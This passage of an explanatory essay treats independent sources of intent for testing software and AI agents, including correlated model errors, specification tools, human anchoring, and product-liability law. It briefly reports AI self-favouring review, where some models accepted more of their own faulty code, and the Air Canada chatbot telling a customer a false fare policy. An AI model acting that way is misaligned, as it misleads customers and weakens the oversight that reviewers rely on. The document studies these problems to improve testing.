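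The experiment started a long dispute, which we know mostly from Knight and Leveson's side. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes and answers Avizienis and his former students, who thought the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and the problem was too small. The critics pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, where six teams followed stricter rules. Of the 82 faults removed from the teams' programs before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

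Knight and Leveson replied that quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that the Los Angeles group had published no test of whether the failures were independent. They added that the group's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams little room to differ. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs that reached the same conclusion as theirs and included one of the critics on its team.

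Mark Joseph, one of the former students, made a criticism that deserves more weight in testing than it had in that dispute. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors at the same moment. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no usable result has failed too. That is right for an aircraft, which has to keep flying, but two different wrong answers help a tester because they show that something needs investigating. Joseph's point still doesn't justify the assumption of independence, because the outcome was the same when the researchers repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results.

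Later work by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, finds clear evidence that separate versions improve reliability to some extent, but no agreement on how much. The improvement is even harder to quantify for life-critical software, because Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates such software requires.

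Better isolation probably prevents some shared mistakes, as the critics argued, but only those that people pass to each other. It would not have prevented the mistake of forgetting the 180 degrees, because the students who made it had not copied anyone.

### Errors that language models share

Language models can now write separate versions of a program with little effort. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the original 200-test screening. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

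Most of the faulty programs made errors when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one may contain them. Programs in all three languages, from several companies' models, contained this mistake. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

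Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most members share.

Models also share mistakes about facts and rules. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) compares 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote provides no way to tell which one. If 87% of joint errors match in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.5 leaves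 a 5.3% chance that two sources are wrong when they agree.

Choosing models from different companies may not make them independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. Those models are old now, but the finding suggests that progress alone may not make models better checks on each other, since models that make fewer errors can still make more similar ones.

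A model is probably an even weaker check on its own work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models review code without telling them its source. Three of OpenAI's models accepted between 68% and 82% of their own faulty code, but only 37% to 52% of the faulty code from other models. Four of the other seven showed no clear preference for their own code, partly because they accepted nearly everything.

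### Contradictions within one program

A single program can also contain several accounts of the same thing. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Dawson Engler and colleagues used these accounts to find faults without a specification, treating code as evidence of what its programmers believed. A line that reads data from a memory address implies that the programmer believed the address was valid, while a line that first checks the address implies that the programmer believed it might not be. If the code reads from an address after a check has shown it to be empty, the two beliefs contradict each other, and at least one is wrong.

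Some beliefs are only habits. Programmers who lock a piece of data before using it normally unlock it afterwards, so a place where they don't is suspicious. Engler and colleagues ranked such exceptions with a standard statistic:

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of places where the pattern could apply, e is the number where it does, and p₀ is the share expected by default. With p₀ = 0.9, a pattern that holds in 999 of 1,000 places scores 10.4, while one that holds in nine of ten scores 0. The exception to the first pattern therefore ranks much higher on the list. The method found hundreds of bugs in large systems, including Linux and OpenBSD.

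As with specification mining, comparison can't reveal a mistake that appears in all 1,000 places, because none of them differs from the rest. Builders can also remove a contradiction without correcting the mistake. If the shop's refund tool had the right limit and its prompt the wrong one, a builder who wanted them to match might copy the prompt's 1,000 into the tool. This would make the agent consistent but remove the only sign of the mistake inside it. When two parts of an agent disagree, someone should find out which is right before making them match.

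### Writing a specification without seeing the tests

Coding tasks usually come with two accounts of what the new code should do, a description in words and a set of tests. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, describe a tool that looks for contradictions between them before a coding agent starts work:

1. A language model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests. It writes a specification in the proof language Lean, which can also run programs.
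2. The model separately translates the tests into Lean, with instructions not to judge or repair them.
3. It connects the two by working out which input to the specification each test describes.
4. Lean checks whether the specification fails any of the translated tests.

If it does, Lean has proved that no program f can satisfy both:

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

In one task, the description required years to have four digits, so the year 1 should appear as 0001. An altered test expected 001. The specification produced 0001, and Lean confirmed that it conflicted with the test.

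Biyani and Dvijotham hid the tests in the first step because a specification based on a wrong test would repeat its mistake and therefore match the test. This is the circularity argument applied to tests instead of a prompt. They left the existing code visible, but only as context, because it could also be faulty.

The researchers altered a test in each of 349 tasks so that it contradicted the description, then tried the tool on those tasks. The table compares the tool with five votes by a model that read the task and judged it. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol.

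| Outcome | SpecGuard | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% (51.1% with a proof) | 60.2% |
| Reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Could not decide | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard did not find more conflicts with this model, although it found 72.8% with Claude Fable 5. Its main advantage was that it rarely cleared a faulty task. It found nine of 22 real conflicts from public software projects and proved eight of those nine.

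A proof here is reliable only if both translations are accurate. The researchers checked 60 proofs by hand and judged 52 to be faithful to the task. One of the others would have held regardless of the test's expected result, because the comparison never used it. Since one model does all the translating, it could also misread a phrase in the description and a comment in the test in the same way, which would hide the conflict between them.

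The proof also doesn't show which side is wrong. SpecGuard treats the test as wrong because Biyani and Dvijotham assume that the description is right. That assumption is reasonable for a user's bug report, but it would be a poor one for a description that another model had written from the tests. For 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description never mentioned, so there was nothing to compare it with.

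### Writing a specification from the tests

Cuadron and Gupta based the coding requests in their benchmark on existing tests. The benchmark consists of 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the history of 140 real projects. A language model wrote each request using the tests that the project's developers had added, along with their messages and related bug reports. The researchers told the model that the tests were the "source of truth" and that it should ignore the messages and reports wherever they disagreed with the tests.

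The request needs to cover everything the tests check because the coding agents never see the tests that will grade them and have only the request to work from. Otherwise, an agent could do everything the request asked for and still fail. The researchers also required every new test to fail on the old code and pass on the developers' version, and they had models from three companies review each request until all three accepted it.

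These checks show that the requests, the tests and the developers' code are consistent with each other, but not that the developers were right. If a developer made the same mistake in the code and in its test, the request will specify the mistaken behavior, and an agent that avoids it will fail the test. Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge that their requests and tests are not independent, and that the benchmark measures correctness against fixed tests rather than what users want. SpecGuard would look for a disagreement between a bug report and a test, but here the model's instructions were to discard it.

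The tests are still useful because they are independent of the agents they grade. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains on their own, and 59% when they were told only that verification had failed and could try once to repair each failed request. A business could therefore reasonably copy this design to check whether an agent did what a request asked, but it would be a mistake to use it to document what an old system ought to do.

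### Disagreement about written rules

When several models follow the same rules but act differently, the rules may be unclear. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values, and put them to twelve models from four companies. The models' answers diverged significantly on more than 70,000 of them. Many of these cases led the researchers to principles that contradict each other or allow more than one interpretation.

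Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things. A comparison of five OpenAI models is more informative, because one published document sets the rules for all of them. Cases in which all five broke these rules were 5 to 13 times as common on requests where the models disagreed strongly. This measure is uncertain because the models that judged compliance agreed with each other only moderately.

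The shop could use the same method on its Danish website by giving several models the prompt that says "refund up to 100" without naming a currency, then having a simulated customer ask for 400 kroner. If some models issue the refund and others call a manager, the prompt needs clarifying. If they all issue it, that may only reflect a shared tendency to interpret such amounts as euros. Either way, only the owner can say which currency was meant.

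### When every agent fails

Agents that agree with each other can also expose a mistake in a test. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, tested three agents on 41 kinds of electrical engineering task. He treated different failures as a difference in ability, but when all three agents failed in the same way, he first suspected the task. He found several badly described tasks this way, and the agents recovered once he corrected the descriptions.

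In one task, the agents had to find the damaged section of a power line from customer complaints and sensors that register a fault current. All three chose the same section, which fitted both kinds of evidence, but the grading program accepted only a different one. The program contained an error about which sensors the current would reach. The benchmark's reference solution had passed every check because it came from the same code as the grader. Unlike the reference solution, the three agents were an independent source because they had their own knowledge of physics.

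When all the agents fail a task, Trashchenkov suspects the task is faulty and inspects it. He found that one battery-scheduling task was sound and all three agents were wrong. He expects the rule to become less useful as tasks get harder and agents fail sound tasks more often. Correlated errors add to the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models answered the same 160 questions incorrectly in a large public test. On seven of those questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

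The rule could also mislead the shop. Suppose a tester takes a test from the written refund policy and runs it on three agents, each built on a different company's model but all using the shop's prompt. The test requires a manager's approval for the 400-euro lamp refund. All three agents pay the refund at once, so they fail in the same way, and under the rule the test is probably wrong. A tester who didn't investigate further would change the test to match the prompt, without noticing that all three agents took the 1,000-euro limit from the same line of it. Their agreement is therefore no stronger evidence than one agent's answer.

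## People as a source of intent

The tester with three identical failures could settle the matter by asking the shop's owner whether a 400-euro refund needs approval. But a question can lead people towards the answer the agent already gives, and it isn't always obvious who to ask.

### Whose intent counts

The business that deploys an agent is its operator, and the customers who write to it are its users. The agent can also affect people who never use it. Who gets to decide depends on the question. The operator sets the limit on refunds the agent can issue without approval, since the operator's money is at stake, but only the customer can say which of two lamps they are returning.

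Sometimes these people want incompatible things. Suppose a courier leaves a lamp with a neighbour, and the customer asks the agent for the neighbour's phone number, which is in the delivery record. The shop's owner wants customers to find their lamps without calling the shop. The neighbour has never dealt with the agent and may not want the shop to share the number. Giving it out would satisfy the customer and the owner, but the tester can't decide whether the agent should pass the test by counting how many people are satisfied.

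Somebody has to decide whose wishes take priority here before a tester can know the correct behaviour, although Barr and colleagues' term "ground truth" suggests that a tester could discover it with enough effort. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a format for specifying agents that ranks policies by priority, so a rule against exposing personal data can outrank the instruction to be helpful. One of its examples is a customer-service agent whose top priority is protecting personal data, followed by identity checks, the limits of the customer's plan, confirmation and suspected fraud. Under that order, the agent should not disclose the neighbour's number, and a test can check that it doesn't.

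Another business might reasonably move suspected fraud higher up the list. The neighbour has no say in the order and depends on the product team to think of people who never contact the shop. Writing the order down lets everyone see what the team decided, but some may still object.

### Stating a rule and approving one

If the owner states the refund limit before seeing the agent's rules, the answer depends on the owner's wishes and memory. It may be wrong, but the mistake won't come from those rules. If the tester first shows the owner the extracted rule "refunds up to 1,000 euros need no approval", the answer may depend on that rule too, because people's judgements tend to stay close to a value they have just seen (anchoring). The owner's approval is evidence only if the owner is less likely to approve a wrong limit than a right one.

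Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, report a small example from a study of programmers. A function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the right answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw this answer approved it, but when the researchers hid it and asked programmers to work out the result, half said 3. Some of those who approved 0 would therefore probably have answered differently if asked to work it out. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3.

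On another task, everyone who saw a wrong result rejected it. Only a few people saw each version, so the study can't show how common anchoring is, but it does show that people who answer first can be less accurate than people who approve a suggestion. But the mistakes of people who answer first are more useful to a tester, because they will usually conflict with the agent's behaviour and prompt someone to investigate.

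### Whether people notice wrong assertions

*Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments. In the first, described earlier, 49 people tested Java classes by hand or with EvoSuite. Another 48 people took part in the second. The researchers inserted five faults into each class, and EvoSuite's assertions recorded the faulty behaviour as correct. Participants had an hour to work out which assertions were wrong, using the class's documentation.

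For one class in the first experiment, correcting the generated assertions could have revealed an average of three of the five faults, but participants who used the tool found an average of only 0.38. They tended to keep the tests they started with, even bad ones. For another class, a configuration error made EvoSuite generate misleading tests, and no participant remarked on it.

The second experiment was less discouraging. In the first, people who used the tool had more wrong tests for every class than people working by hand. In the second, the difference was small for two of the four classes, and for a third the people working by hand had more wrong tests, though that could be chance.

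*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 86 Python programmers. Participants saw short functions, each with its description and an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was right. They recognised 73.9% of the right assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better. People who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97.

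Plain-language explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Incomplete explanations made people more confident than no explanation did, but no more accurate. This matters because tools often present extracted rules with a short explanation. But the programmers had a harder task than the shop's owner would, because they were comparing a logical formula with somebody else's description, while the owner would be reading a sentence about their own business.

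Strangers can judge assertions too, if they have good documentation. In *CrowdOracles*, Pastore, Mariani and Fraser paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare EvoSuite's assertions with the documentation and correct them. Workers who had not taken a qualification test recognised only 20% of the wrong assertions, fewer than if they had chosen at random among the four possible answers. Qualified workers did much better, especially on a simple and well-documented class.

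The table shows how one person's approval would change an initial 10% chance that a rule is wrong, given the accuracy measured in each study.

| Who approves the rule | Wrong assertions rejected | Right assertions accepted | Chance of a mistake after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programmers | 49% | 74% | 7.1% |
| Qualified crowd, simple cases | 87% | 92% | 1.6% |
| Qualified crowd, hard cases | 78% | 62% | 3.7% |

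The studies used different tasks, so the table doesn't show that crowds are better than programmers. The hard cases also included only seven assertions. Even the weakest judges still provide some evidence, whereas the derived tests would leave the chance at 10%.

Adding more workers helped only with the simple cases. With 20 workers per assertion and a 60% majority, the crowd made no wrong decisions on the simple cases and left 6% undecided. On the hard cases, it got four of the seven assertions right and two wrong. Misleading documentation caused some of these errors, and workers who read the same misleading documentation are not independent sources. For example, the documentation led workers to expect a table to have a capacity of 174 when the correct value was 3.

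### Choosing between concrete examples

*Intent formalisation* means translating what people informally want into specifications that a computer can check. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that only the user can ultimately say whether such a specification is right. For example, a user who asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could want to keep one copy of the 2 or remove both. Most people would find it easier to choose between the two results than to write a precise rule.

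TiCoder, the system in the study by Fakhoury and colleagues, uses such choices. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests from the user's request. TiCoder runs every test on every program and starts with the test that divides the programs most evenly:

s(t) = min(p, f) / max(p, f)

Here p is the number of programs that pass test t, and f is the number that fail it. The user sees an input with a proposed result and answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined". TiCoder removes the programs that conflict with the answer and keeps the approved tests for later use. In another version, the user supplies the result.

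Suppose a model writes four versions of the shop's refund rule, with limits of 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 euros. A test with a 20-euro refund scores 0, because all four versions allow it without approval. A 400-euro refund scores 1, because two versions allow it and two require a manager's approval. If the owner wants approval for 400 euros but not for 80, only the version with the 100-euro limit fits.

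In the user study, 15 programmers, most of them PhD students, looked for a correct program among five suggestions. They judged the suggestions correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder, 84% when TiCoder asked pass-or-fail questions, and 64% when it asked them to supply results. Only the improvement to 84% was statistically significant. Participants reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder. The researchers assigned the tasks and took the correct answers from a public benchmark, so the study measured how well people applied a given intent rather than how well they expressed their own.

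*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that TiCoder needed an average of 1.7 questions on one benchmark and 1.5 on another to find a test that matched the user's intent. Real users may need more questions because they can make mistakes, and one wrong answer can rule out every correct program.

The candidates can themselves copy the implementation. If the model writes them from the shop's existing prompt, all four will probably have a limit of 1,000 euros. Every test will then score 0, leaving TiCoder no basis for choosing the question about 400 euros. Writing the candidates from a fresh request avoids this, but the right rule may still be missing. An owner who wanted a limit of 150 euros would give the same answers about 400 and 80 euros, and would end up with the version with a limit of 100.

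### Questions before the work starts

*OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) uses longer questioning to build and change operating systems. An agent reads the developer's request and the relevant code, then "grills" the developer about whatever is unclear or contradictory. After each answer, the agent looks at the code again and sometimes asks further questions, until it and the developer agree on what the change should do.

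The system records the result in a Plan and a Specification. The Plan states the goals, what the change must not affect, which parts of the code it may touch and how to tell when it is finished. The Specification describes the required behaviour in more detail. In one example, the goal is to stop one isolated network environment on a shared Linux machine from using up a resource that others need. The Plan sets a limit for ordinary users and forbids changes to the existing interface. Here too, somebody had to decide how to balance one user's wishes against everyone else's.

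An operating system built this way passed all 70 functional tests. On 11 bug-fixing tasks in Linux, the agent system was 1.8 times as accurate as OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. These results reflect the whole agent system, including a reviewing agent and tools for running the code, so they don't show how much the questions contributed.

The agent reads the existing code before speaking to the developer, so the code influences its questions. This helps the agent notice complications that the developer forgot. But the agent asks about things that seem unresolved, and the shop's limit of 1,000 euros would seem clear. If the agent extracted the current rules before asking about a change to delivery times, it could easily copy the limit into the new specification without mentioning it. The shop could reduce this risk by having the owner answer a few basic questions before the agent reads anything.

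### Writing the specification before the prompt

Rehan reverses the usual order of work by having a product team first write down the agent's tools, ranked policies and decisions, with examples for vague terms. One language model turns this document into tests, and another rewrites the prompt until the agent passes them. A second set of tests, hidden from the model that rewrites the prompt, checks whether the agent has learned the general rule or only the visible cases. A third model makes deliberately faulty versions of the prompt to find out whether the visible tests catch them.

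The team members see their own document, and the system records the tests and the finished prompt. In trials with four invented agents, 11 of 12 attempts at a first version passed all the visible tests, as did 7 of 12 at a revised version. The successful agents passed an average of 97% of the hidden tests for the first version and 78% for the revision. One revision required a manager's approval for expenses above a cap, much like the shop's refund rule, and only one of three attempts at it succeeded. Some attempts failed because the tests contradicted each other, which can be useful because it can reveal an ambiguous policy.

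Rehan did not study how well people write such specifications. The hidden tests come from the same document as the visible ones, so they would not expose a wrong limit in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also used for every role, and could have misread a vague sentence in the same way when writing the tests and the prompt. A revised version starts from the old prompt, so old behaviour that no test covers may survive. The most independence would be lost if a team wrote the "first" document by summarising the prompt of an agent already in use, because the specification would then be derived from the implementation even if the team followed the method's prescribed order.

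### What to ask the shop's manager

Suppose the owner is away and has authorised the shop's manager to say what the refund policy is. The tester could ask about the limit in several ways:

| Question | Manager's likely answer | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent pays up to 1,000 euros without approval to save customers time. Is that right?" | "Yes, that sounds fine." | Very little, since the manager may just be accepting the suggestion |
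| "Should the agent pay a 20-euro refund without asking you?" | "Yes." | Nothing about whether the limit is 100 or 1,000 |
| "A customer wants 400 euros back for a lamp. What should the agent do?" | "Ask me first." | The prompt is wrong |
| "What is the largest refund the agent may pay without asking you?" | "100 euros." | The prompt is wrong, and the limit should be 100 |

The 400-euro question works because the amount lies between the two limits. A tester who doesn't know the right limit can ask about refunds just below and just above the limit in the prompt. The prompt's limit is too high if the manager wants approval for 999 euros, and too low if the manager would let the agent pay 1,001 euros without approval. The tester can take the amounts from the prompt as long as the manager supplies the expected results without seeing the agent's results.

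This only checks rules that the prompt already contains. To find missing ones, the tester could ask the manager to describe the last few refunds the shop refused. If one customer had kept a lamp for three months, the manager might remember the 30-day return period that the builders left out. PromptPex and AgenTest can suggest such gaps, but the manager knows how the shop wants to handle them.

A manager who has worked alongside the agent for a year may be a less independent source than the tester assumes. After seeing hundreds of 400-euro refunds go through, the manager may sincerely remember 1,000 euros as the policy. The tester can ask where the manager learned the limit and whether anyone has an older record of it.

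### When people forget, disagree or change their minds

Experts miss cases too. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required only that every element of the result appear in both lists, without repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", although a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check exposed the gap by taking examples with known right answers, changing the answers and testing whether the specification still accepted them. The shop could test its written rules against the manager's answers in the same way. A rule that accepts both "ask first" and "pay at once" for the 400-euro lamp is too weak.

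When people disagree about what the agent should do, someone has to decide whose answer counts. If the owner says the limit is 100 euros and the manager says 150, averaging the two gives a limit that neither of them wants. The owner has the authority to set that limit, but neither the owner nor the manager can decide for the neighbour what should be done with a phone number.

People also change their minds when they see an agent at work. The owner might require the manager's approval for refunds above 100 euros, then find that the manager spends every morning approving refunds of 120 euros for broken vases, and raise the limit to 150. The first limit was still a definite intent to test the agent against, because the owner did want approval above 100 euros and changed that for a reason. Zhang and colleagues plan for such changes by letting the developer revise the goals as well as the code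 after each review, and the agents then work from the new version. On this view, people revise their intent as they learn more, and a specification should record its current state.

A revision is hard to tell from anchoring, since in both cases the owner accepts a number after seeing what the agent does. The tester can show the owner the earlier answer beside the agent's behaviour, ask which should change, and write down the reason and the date. An owner who compares 100 with 1,000 and chooses 1,000 has made a decision, but one who only agrees to an extracted rule may not notice that there is a decision to make. In the vase example, the tester would change only the tests for refunds between 100 and 150 euros, so the agent would still fail the test for paying 400 euros for the lamp without asking.

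## Laws, standards and published rules as sources of intent

The shop's owner can raise the refund limit to 150 or even 1,000 euros, because the money is the owner's, but can't simply decide to hand out the neighbour's phone number, because data protection law gives the neighbour rights over it. The owner also can't abolish refunds. In the EU, someone who buys a lamp online can usually return it within 14 days without giving a reason, and an agent that refuses such a return breaks the law even if the owner deliberately instructed it to refuse. Legislators are therefore among the people entitled to decide what the agent may do, and they write the law without having seen its prompt.

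Laws, engineering standards and published rules are useful to a tester because other people wrote them for other purposes, so a typing mistake in the shop's prompt cannot have affected them. But they leave out most of what the shop cares about. For example, no law sets the amount above which a manager has to approve a refund.

### Defects of manufacture and defects of design

American product liability law has a distinction close to the one between execution faults and specification faults. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of the law that courts may adopt or reject, sorts product defects into three categories. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law textbook, reprints the definitions:

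| Defect | When a product has it | What a court compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | It departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | The maker's own design |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | Other designs the maker could have chosen |
| Instructions or warnings | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced foreseeable risks, and without them the product is not reasonably safe | What the maker could have told users |

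The same chapter includes a Texas case that depended on this distinction. In 1999 the rear axle of Tiburicio Ledesma's new Ford pickup came loose, and the truck hit two parked cars. Ledesma blamed a defect in the truck for the loose axle, while Ford blamed the collision. A jury sided with Ledesma, but in 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The trial judge had asked the jury whether the truck's condition made it unreasonably dangerous, but not whether it deviated from Ford's specifications or planned output. The jury could therefore have based its verdict on a bad design, for which Texas law requires proof of a safer alternative.

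Ford's drawings are enough to identify a badly made truck, but not a flaw in the drawings themselves, because every truck built to a flawed drawing will match it.

For the shop's agent, the category depends on which document counts as the design. If it is the owner's written policy, the 1,000 in the prompt departs from the design, as a faulty bolt does. If it is the prompt, the agent matches its design, and a critic would have to argue that a reasonable shop would have built it differently, perhaps with a refund tool that blocks large payments. A tester who has only a derived specification can only compare the agent with its design, and has already chosen the prompt as that design.

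The Restatement is not binding everywhere. In an opinion on the Pennsylvania Courts website, Pennsylvania's supreme court declined to adopt it. American courts also disagree about how to judge a design. An older test judges a product by what consumers expect of it. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) recounts that the third Restatement rejected this test, and that about half the states have dropped or restricted it in favour of weighing risks against benefits. Critics of the consumer expectations test call it vague, while supporters think it serves injured people better.

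### What people are entitled to expect

European Union law still treats a product as defective if it falls short of the safety that the law requires or "that a person is entitled to expect" (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024). "Entitled" refers to what people may rightly expect, so a maker can't lower the standard just by disappointing its customers for years.

The directive expressly covers software. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), its recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive applies to products that first reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed to "after 8 December".

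A court has to consider all the circumstances, and the directive lists several. Some are outside the maker's control, such as mandatory safety requirements, the needs of the intended users and the ways people can be expected to use the product. The list also includes the product's presentation, including its labelling and instructions, which the maker writes. A clear warning may change what a buyer is entitled to expect, so the standard depends partly on the maker, though much less than a specification copied from the product would.

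The lamp refund would not count as damage under this directive, which compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. The shop's owner only lost 400 euros by overpaying a customer. The directive might apply if the agent's prompt gave the wrong bulb for a lamp, a customer followed the agent's advice, and the lamp set fire to the curtains. Lawyers might argue over whether wrong advice is a defect in software at all. But it would be no defence that the agent followed its prompt, because the customer was entitled to expect advice that didn't start a fire.

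The shop may count as the manufacturer, since the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The language model would then be a component from another company. A component's maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect is due to the design of the finished product, so the model's developer could argue that the shop's prompt caused the defect. This matches the two verdicts on the lamp refund, where the model passed and the agent as a whole failed.

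An injured person normally has to prove the defect, but a court must presume one if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. This presumption works like an implicit oracle in software testing, because people can recognise the malfunction without the maker's specification. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

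The evidence could well include the system prompt and the test results. A court would read the prompt to find out what caused the damage, but would take its standard from elsewhere. A maker can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A record of passing derived tests would hardly prove this if checking the lamp's label would have revealed the mistake.

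### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions for use, promotional material and statements, and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The intended purpose helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk, and providers must test high-risk systems against metrics that they set in advance and that suit this purpose.

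A regulator can use these documents to show that a system is unfit for its provider's stated purpose. If a company sells an agent for screening job applicants and its documentation describes only a writing assistant, the contradiction is evidence against the company. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a tester can use the same approach.

The provider writes all three kinds of document, which weakens them as independent evidence. If the shop has a language model write the technical documentation from the prompt and code, the documentation will repeat the limit of 1,000 euros, and the stated purpose will be another specification derived from the implementation. Advertising may be a better source, because the people who write it seldom read the code. If the shop's website promises that a manager approves every refund above 100 euros, the prompt contradicts that promise.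 But advertisements exaggerate, so a tester should treat such a conflict as a reason to ask the owner.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the use they describe. A provider that writes "for adults only" in the manual of a homework agent would still have to consider use by children.

### A chatbot before a tribunal

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the same website, according to which the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction, but did not get it.

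In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including what its chatbot said. A business must take reasonable care to ensure that what it tells customers is accurate and not misleading, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not done so. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for the chatbot's statements, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another, and it awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

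A tester who took the rules from the chatbot would have recorded that travellers may apply within 90 days, even after the trip, and the chatbot would have passed the test. Comparing the chatbot with the airline's own page was enough to reveal the conflict. The page was not fully independent, because it came from the same company, but its author had evidently not copied the chatbot.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the decision doesn't establish whether someone wrote the wrong rule into it or it produced the rule by itself. An engineer would need to know which happened in order to repair the chatbot, but the tribunal didn't, because the duty of care was the same in both cases. The tribunal made Air Canada pay for the wrong answer but didn't decide that it ought to accept late applications, so the airline could still set its own policy.

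The case has limited authority. In a message to a mailing list of lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without providing a copy of them, so a better-prepared airline might have had more success. Even so, the important point for testing is fairly safe. A business can breach its duties to customers through an agent that does exactly what its builders told it to do.

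### Tests from requirements in aviation

Engineers who write software for aircraft have a standard for keeping tests separate from code. DO-178C appeared in December 2011. By then, as Holloway (2015), in *Explicate ‘78*, explains, its predecessor had long been the main route to regulatory approval for software on commercial airplanes. The aim is software that "performs its intended function", and the work goes roughly as follows:

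1. Engineers write requirements for the software, based on what the aircraft system needs from it.
2. Testers write tests from those requirements.
3. They run the tests and record which parts of the code were used. Engineers call this structural coverage.
4. They investigate any code that no test used.

*Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes the goal of the last two steps as showing that the tests are adequate or finding out how to improve them. The order of the steps matters because a tool that wrote its tests from the code could easily reach every line, but those tests would not show whether the requirements were complete.

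Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this work, lists four reasons why code may remain unused. The last column gives examples from the shop's refund tool.

| Reason | Remedy | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement is missing | Add the requirement and tests for it | The tool rounds refunds in kroner, but nobody wrote down how |
| A test is missing | Add the test | The policy covers gift cards, but nobody tested one |
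| Nobody needs the code | Remove it | The tool still handles a discount that ended last year |
| The code runs only in certain configurations | Show that such a configuration exists | The tool has a part for the Danish website |

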